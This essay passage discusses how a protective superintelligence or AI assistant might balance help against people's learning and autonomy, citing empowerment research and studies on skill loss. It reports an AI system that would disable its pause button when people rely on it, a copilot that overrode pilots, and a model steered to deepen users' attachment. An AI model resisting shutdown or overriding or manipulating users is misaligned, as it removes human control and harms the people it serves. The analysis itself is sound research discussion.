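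In the simulations, parents who put great weight on the future sheltered the child little at first and more later, the reverse of the usual advice to withdraw protection gradually. They did this because experience changes the child's beliefs most at the start, when a far-sighted parent has the most to gain from letting the child make mistakes.

A simpler, invented example shows why partial sheltering can be best. A ward (the person under protection) starts with an error of 10. The guardian absorbs a share of the error, s, and the ward feels the rest. The ward's loss each round is the square of the error felt, and the error then falls by half the amount felt. If the guardian absorbs half, the ward feels 5, loses 25 and starts the next round with an error of 7.5. The guardian leaves after three rounds, and the ward faces the fourth alone.

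| Share absorbed | Loss over three rounds | Error left | Loss in the fourth round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 131 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 133 |
| Half (s = 0.5) | 47 | 4.2 | 18 | 65 |
| All (s = 1) | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Absorbing half of the error produces the smallest losses of the three. Under full sheltering, the ward loses nothing until the guardian leaves, but it then still has the error it started with. If it stays alone for good, full sheltering has only postponed its losses, which add up to 133, the same as if it had never had a guardian.

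### A protector that never leaves

If the guardian in the example stays forever, full sheltering does the ward no harm, and either alternative makes the ward suffer for no benefit. This complicates the hope that a wise superintelligence would act as wise parents do. Parents let their children make mistakes partly because childhood ends and parents die. A permanent guardian that cared only about people's losses could conclude by the same reasoning that it should never let anyone fail.

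A superintelligence would need some other reason to hold back, and one is that it might not be permanent. It could break down or lose to a stronger AI. In the example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the guardian disappears after three rounds, and that otherwise it stays and shelters the ward fully. The guardian should then absorb about 98% of the harm from each mistake. Even if the chance is 50%, it should absorb about 80%. A small risk of losing the guardian justifies only small lessons, unless mistakes would do people much more harm once they were alone. If they would do ten times as much harm, a 5% chance of being alone matters as much as a 50% chance did before. The argument therefore supports keeping people in practice at preventing pandemics much more strongly than it supports making them do their own accounts.

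A better reason is that competence can be worth having for its own sake. After three rounds, the fully sheltered ward is safe but knows no more than it did at the start. If the ward minds not having learned, its remaining error counts as a loss even while the guardian covers it. Absorbing half is then better than absorbing everything if the ward minds being unable to do the task at least slightly more than half as much as it would mind the resulting failure.

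The guardian would have to let people decide for themselves how much they value learning from their mistakes, because letting someone fail in order to improve them is the kind of paternal treatment Kant objected to. One person may also want different amounts of help in different parts of life. A woman who runs a risky business might want to learn how to choose suppliers but be glad to have her tax returns done for her.

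Lizzeri and Siniscalchi point out that the parent in their model can't explain the task or demonstrate it. A guardian could do both. It could cover a loss, then tell the woman exactly what she would have lost and why. If the ward in the example learned as much from an explanation as from a loss, full sheltering would reduce its error to 1.25 without any losses, so there would be no trade-off between protection and learning.

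Some lessons can be taught by explanation. Most of us would rather learn that food is contaminated from a notice than by eating it. But telling the boy at the corner shop that the shopkeeper is patient wouldn't help him much, because he lacks the experience of being served. A guardian that explained things could shelter people more without making them helpless, though explanation could not replace practice at anything that takes nerve or skill.

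The model also implies that larger differences in ability lead to more correction, because the parent corrects a fraction of the gap between the child's judgement and its own. Lizzeri and Siniscalchi use this to explain why adoptive parents, who resemble their children less on average, seem to be more protective than biological ones. A superintelligence would see a gap between its judgement and ours almost everywhere, so even if it corrected only a modest fraction of each mistake, it would be correcting people constantly.

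### Better rules instead of personal rescue

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) proposes a different way to help and describes two ways in which a much stronger helper can harm people. Its help can be so thorough that their choices no longer affect how things turn out, or they can come to trust the help so completely that they stop making an effort. Yudkowsky considers having the AI hide its help, as Tegmark's protector god does, but rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

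Yudkowsky illustrates the loss of control with an AI that ensures someone makes at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. Although she seems to have done nearly everything herself, the AI would have given her the full million if she had done nothing. He compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 at the start and leaves the rest to her.

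| | She works hard | She does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | $999,750 | $0 |
| **AI that tops her up to $1,000,000** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **AI that gives a fixed $1,000,000** | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The fixed gift is 4,000 times as large, but it leaves her more control, because every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer. The size of an AI's gift is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI interferes. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested a better test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less.

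The same test shows that even a good secure base weakens the incentive to work hard. Without a guardian, the woman's business would gain her 10 or lose her 30, so success leaves her 40 better off than failure. If the guardian covers the whole loss, the difference falls to 10. Insurers deal with this by making customers pay the first part of any claim, which is a form of partial sheltering.

Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful helper could give people a world with better rules and then leave them to live in it. He was struck that courts follow precedent even when a judge could think of something better, because people can plan only if they know how the law will treat them. Gravity is reliable in a similar way, so engineers learn how it works and design aeroplanes around it instead of praying for exceptions. His later summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, adds that the rules should be the same for everyone,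 and that the benefit should come from choosing them well at the start instead of from pressure on individual lives.

A guardian might make lethal engineered viruses impossible to grow and pay a year's income to anyone whose business failed. The woman could look up what she would receive if her business failed, and decide accordingly. She would have a secure base without anyone watching how she ran the business. If the guardian instead rescued people as it saw fit, she would be less sure that it would help her, and if she succeeded, she would be less sure that the success was her own.

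Another reader objected that the rules people most want use ideas such as injury or cruelty, which only an intelligent being could apply, so people would still live under a mind that interpreted the rules for them. Yudkowsky replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because people and judges think alike. He admitted that a mind smarter than ours would be harder to predict. His proposal therefore suits simple protections, such as a guaranteed income, better than protection from a cruel husband.

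The choice of rules matters as much as their stability, because stable rules can still leave people with nothing to do. A rule that no child will ever drown would be as predictable as gravity, but it would still be overprotective.

### Assistants that leave people more options

Since 2005, computer scientists have had a measure, called empowerment, of how much someone's choices affect what happens. It is the most information a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Suppose a woman stands in a hall with eight doors, each leading to a different room. The room she ends up in shows which door she picked, and identifying one door out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits. If a guardian locks six of the doors for her safety, her choice carries only 1 bit. If the guardian takes her straight to the best room, her choice carries none.

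An assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment has a reason to give her more options and a reason not to choose among them for her. It also doesn't need to know her goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this on a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person trying to reach a goal. When the person started in the centre, an assistant that tried to guess the goal always succeeded if it had just two candidates and one was right. If neither was right, it succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. An assistant that increased empowerment always succeeded, although the person took almost twice as many steps as with the goal-guessing assistant when one of its candidates was right.

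Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot that did not have the landing site's location. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained partly to increase a rough approximation of empowerment, which was quicker to compute, and 17% of the time with a copilot trained without it. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, however, the copilot overrode the pilots and kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere and landing would have lowered the empowerment score.

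In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare their aim to that of a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome. They made the idea workable in more complicated settings by measuring how much influence a person's usual actions have, rather than the most influence the person could have. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant and a simulated cook scored 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for Du's method. They did not test it with real people.

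They also describe a problem similar to that of the hovering spacecraft. A couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. People often use their freedom to give up options, by marrying, taking a vow or settling in one town. A guardian that cared only about empowerment could become like a father so anxious to keep his daughter's options open that he objects to every man she wants to marry.

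More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a programming assistant to write the obvious next stretch of code and then stop, so that the programmer could make the next real decision. A language model estimated how predictable each stretch was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest one that was predictable enough.

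A study of 18 programmers compared a new assistant with an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78% preferred the new one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant. Programmers accepted slightly more of its suggestions (8.1% against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study used competition puzzles and gave people 15 minutes with each assistant, so it can't show whether they became better or worse programmers.

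Still, this is a working example of help that stops before it takes over, though it depends on the assistant not knowing too much. The assistant learned to stop where the programmer's next step became hard to predict, and Ellis and colleagues deliberately hid the programmer's problem from the model that judged predictability. A superintelligence might be able to predict nearly every step, and if it followed the same rule, it would then write the whole program.

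Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have gone furthest towards defining an objective for a system that looks after many people at once. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they measure a person's power by roughly how many goals the person could reach, allowing for ignorance and mistakes. They tested it on a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and then move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

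*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant serving a single user can reduce other people's options. Heitzig and Potham therefore give the most weight to those with the least power. In their 2025 version, no gain to one person who already has a choice between two options can justify taking away someone else's last such choice.

Their newer paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), works out mathematically how such a system would behave in several simple situations. It would commit in advance to responding to people in known ways, so that they could plan better. It would also check its orders. If people gave the wrong order one time in ten, it would typically ask them to confirm once, which would reduce the chance of its carrying out a wrong order to about 1%. This behavior is close to what one would want from a secure base.

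The system would usually let people pause it, but not if pausing it would take away too much of what they could do with its help. Its reason to disable the pause button would grow stronger as people came to rely on it more.

This happens because the measure counts what people can do *with* the system. A man who can get anything by asking scores highly even if he can do nothing by himself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, likewise doesn't treat the loss of a skill as disempowerment in itself. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham would make the system assume that it has a small chance of failing. This matches Lizzeri and Siniscalchi's conclusion that a protector has a reason to let people learn if it expects that they may one day have to manage without it. As the ward's example showed, a small chance of failure gives only a weak reason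 unless the failure would be very harmful.

### Waiting to be called when you can see what is coming

A guardian might foresee harm that nobody else had noticed, so it could not simply wait for people to ask for help. Suppose it knows that a man's roof will collapse next winter. He hasn't seen the rot, so he won't ask. A neighbour who didn't know about it would be blameless when the roof fell in, but a guardian that knew and kept quiet would have let it happen.

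A guardian might intrude even when it does nothing. If it can predict the outcome of everything people attempt, and would step in whenever it disliked an outcome enough, then it has accepted every outcome that occurs. A woman who built a business without any money from the guardian might still wonder whether it had merely allowed her to succeed.

A secure base can help without being asked, as a good mother does when she catches her baby before it falls. With an adult, the guardian can usually give a warning instead. If a man learns that his roof is rotting, he can mend it, hire a builder or sell the house, so the warning gives him choices he didn't have before.

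But a friend might have such a warning for him once a year, whereas a superintelligence could find something every few minutes, such as a loose stair carpet, a pension in the wrong fund, or a remark he is about to make that will annoy his sister. Each warning might be worth giving on its own, but together they would be unbearable. A guardian that weighed each one separately would become an overprotective parent even though no single decision looked wrong.

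It would need a rule that limits the total, such as speaking up only when the harm is grave, hard to undo and unknown to the person. That rule would cover the roof and leave out the sister. People could also ask for more or less than this. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to take the genetic test that would show whether they will develop it, and a guardian could respect a similar wish not to know.

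A superintelligence might also choose not to make certain forecasts, as a parent may decide not to read a teenager's diary. If it never predicted how marriages would turn out, it could not steer them, and a happy couple would have no reason to wonder whether it had. But it would also miss the warning signs in marriages that end in murder.

Engineered plagues would do too much harm for the guardian to avoid watching people altogether. To stop them, it would have to watch laboratories, and perhaps everyone able to make a plague at home. Watching is not the same as taking over, but Parker's questionnaire rightly includes "Invaded my privacy", and people who know they are being watched may become more timid even if nobody ever stops them. A guardian could reduce this harm by looking only for plagues and ignoring everything else it saw, if people could check that it did.

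A superintelligence could probably be available without intruding much on private life if it valued people's competence and committed to rules they could understand. Keeping that commitment would be harder for it than for a parent. Parents who let their teenagers climb mountains know that a few climbers die, but they don't know which trip will end badly. A superintelligence might know, and its rules would sometimes require it to give one warning and then let the climber go.

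## What help from present AI systems does to skill and reliance

Nobody can yet observe a guardian letting someone make a dangerous climb, but hundreds of millions of people can already get help at any hour from capable AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants mostly answer requests and don't protect people. An assistant that helps a woman plan a business won't cover her losses if the business fails. Assistants are therefore poor evidence on whether people take more risks when someone will protect them from the consequences, but better evidence on how constantly available help affects people's skills and how much people choose to hand over.

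### Practising with help and then working alone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI assistants on nearly a thousand high-school students. The students practised mathematics at a Turkish school in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give them answers. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. The rest practised without AI. Afterwards, everyone took a test alone.

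| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (gave answers) | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor (gave hints) | 127% better | About the same |

The GPT Base students resemble the boy whose father bought the bread. They got through the task but missed the practice, and did worse when they had to manage alone. But the father stepped in unasked, while these students could ask for the answers, so help can do this harm without being intrusive.

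Students who used GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those working alone, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they scored no higher on the test. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without improving the students' ability. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. People under a guardian could make the same mistake, since it is easy to think one is managing well when life goes smoothly with help.

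In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults who already knew how to program. They gave 52 software developers two tasks using a library, or package of ready-made code, that was new to all of them. Half the developers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a later quiz without AI, they scored about 50%, while the others scored 65% to 67% (published figures differ slightly). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves. On average, the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

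Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the developers' screens and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
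| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Developers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, or more. Two of them let the AI write the code before they tried to understand it, so having the work done for them did not prevent them from learning. But the groups are very small and the developers chose their own approach, so the scores may partly reflect how curious they already were.

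*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily people gave up, which is closer to exploration than a quiz score is. In the second experiment, 585 adults worked on fractions, about half of them with an assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they could skip. People who had lost the assistant solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. They also skipped slightly more (10% compared with 7%), but that difference could be due to chance. An earlier experiment found larger gaps, but its method of excluding weaker participants may have exaggerated them.

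The harm was mainly to the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who had never had the assistant. All these groups had done about equally well beforehand, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap. They may have differed in how much they cared about solving the fraction problems, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Still, the result resembles Leonard's finding that young children gave up sooner after an adult took over.

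In all three studies, the harm appeared only after the help was removed, and a permanent guardian would never leave. A developer who always has AI can manage despite a poor quiz score until the AI makes a mistake he can't find.

### When help leaves people more capable

Trials from the second half of 2026 are less discouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher on another a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

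About 9% of the AI users, probably around seven students, had the AI do the work. Graders rated their essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when these students had to write alone.

These students may have done better than Bastani's because they were learning facts and ideas, which an AI can explain, whereas fractions and debugging take practice. Most of them used AI much as a child uses a supportive parent, getting help with what they didn't understand and doing the work themselves. But the researchers chose the topics, so the study couldn't test whether the students would attempt anything bolder.

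Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments, including Bastani's, that steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, through methods such as withholding answers and requiring learners to take notes. Later test scores rose in four of the six. This is better evidence than the differences among Shen and Tamkin's developers, because learners were randomly assigned to be steered or not.

Other recent studies found smaller effects, or effects that are harder to interpret:

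- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested adults immediately after they lost access to AI. Some of their gains remained, and there was no sign of harm.
- In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI finished a game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, against 22 for people without it. They had no reliable advantage once they played alone. Those who did best with AI tended to do worse without it, perhaps because weaker players relied on it most.
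- *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) let people decide whether to ask for help with logic puzzles. Those who asked later solved 3.42 a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, but they may have been slower to start with.
- *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on a graduate admissions test. Nobody practised alone for comparison, so either kind of tutor might have added little.

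A study of colonoscopy comes closer to the case of a guardian, because the AI systems used in this examination watch the video and mark possible growths without being asked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites the study's figures from several hospitals. When doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. If the AI caused the drop, even trained adults can lose some of their vigilance when something else keeps watch. However, the study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

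Nobody knows whether AI is eroding skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials can measure learning but involve few people, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn.

### Whether people use a chatbot as a secure base

In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) surveyed 56 young Chinese adults who used AI and reported that 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% as a secure base. They asked two questions about each role and counted anyone who said yes to at least one.

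| Role | Is AI among those you... | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe haven | want to be with when upset or down? | 11 (20%) |
| Safe haven | would count on for advice? | 42 (75%) |
| Secure base | would want to tell first about an achievement? | 9 (16%) |
| Secure base | can always count on? | 22 (39%) |

The 75% for a secure base can't be right, because at most 31 people, or 55%, can have said yes to either question, and only if nobody said yes to both. The safe-haven figure comes mostly from people who count on AI for advice, and people also count on encyclopedias for that. Only a fifth wanted AI with them when they were upset.

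Even if the percentage were correct, it would not show that these people explore more, because neither secure-base question is about exploring. A man could always count on his chatbot yet use it mainly to avoid phoning anyone. Cheng and colleagues have since developed a 15-item scale with a "secure base" part, but it also relies on users' descriptions of themselves.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers would put people in a new situation where exploring has some downside and see whether they explore while the AI is available and draw back when it isn't. The effect would also have to depend on that particular AI, because a secure base is someone specific. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with chatbots.

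The best sign of a secure base so far comes from a software developer in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), who described being "more willing to use new tooling I don't understand". The secure-base model predicts this, but it is one person's account, and some others in the study were still uneasy about applying their new knowledge without AI.

People can also become attached to an AI without becoming more secure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a closer relationship with users. Over a month, users grew more distressed about separation from the AI, even as they felt less understood and less connected. Both changes occurred with every version of the AI, but faster with those that sought closeness. Ainsworth's secure babies protested less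 when their mothers left the room, so this pattern looks more like insecurity than a secure base.

### Handing over decisions

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

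Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. These figures measure potential rather than actual harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying, and they came back for the next message. This resembles a parent ordering in a restaurant for an anxious child, which SPACE teaches parents to stop doing. Someone who never has to write an awkward message misses the same kind of practice as a child who never has to order. Claude wasn't intruding, because these users weren't trying to write the messages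 themselves.

Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to the risky conversations than to the average conversation. The share was below average when users had acted on the AI's words in ways that weren't true to themselves, which they often regretted. It stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't noticed it was false. Only some users leave ratings, so others may feel differently.

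If the pattern is general, a guardian that learned from people's approval could gradually come to do too much for them. Sharma and colleagues tested one safeguard, a model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It did not reliably give lower scores to responses that took over people's judgements or decisions.

### Reliance that people would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to deal with reliance. Anthropic uses the document in training, but published it a month after the conversations that Sharma's team studied, so those conversations don't test it. The constitution allows reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on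 Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

The constitution also warns against paternalism. If Claude disagrees with how someone wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should try to fix it their way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out but need not fix them. A guardian that did the same would tell the man about his rotting roof and leave the repair to him.

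Much of what people hand over to AI fits neither parental model. A biologist who has AI write a program she will use once is freeing her time for other things, not avoiding something she fears or being encouraged to try something bolder. Baltes similarly thought nursing-home residents could sensibly save their strength by accepting help with dressing. *Who's in Charge?* also doesn't treat deferring to someone as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them.

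It is harder to know what people would endorse when they misjudge how the help affects them. At the end of Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points. The real effect was 3.9 points, and students who had been free to use AI guessed 3.0. Those students had also just taken a test without it, which may have helped them judge. A guardian could offer people a similar chance to try a task with and without help before they decide how much of it to hand over.
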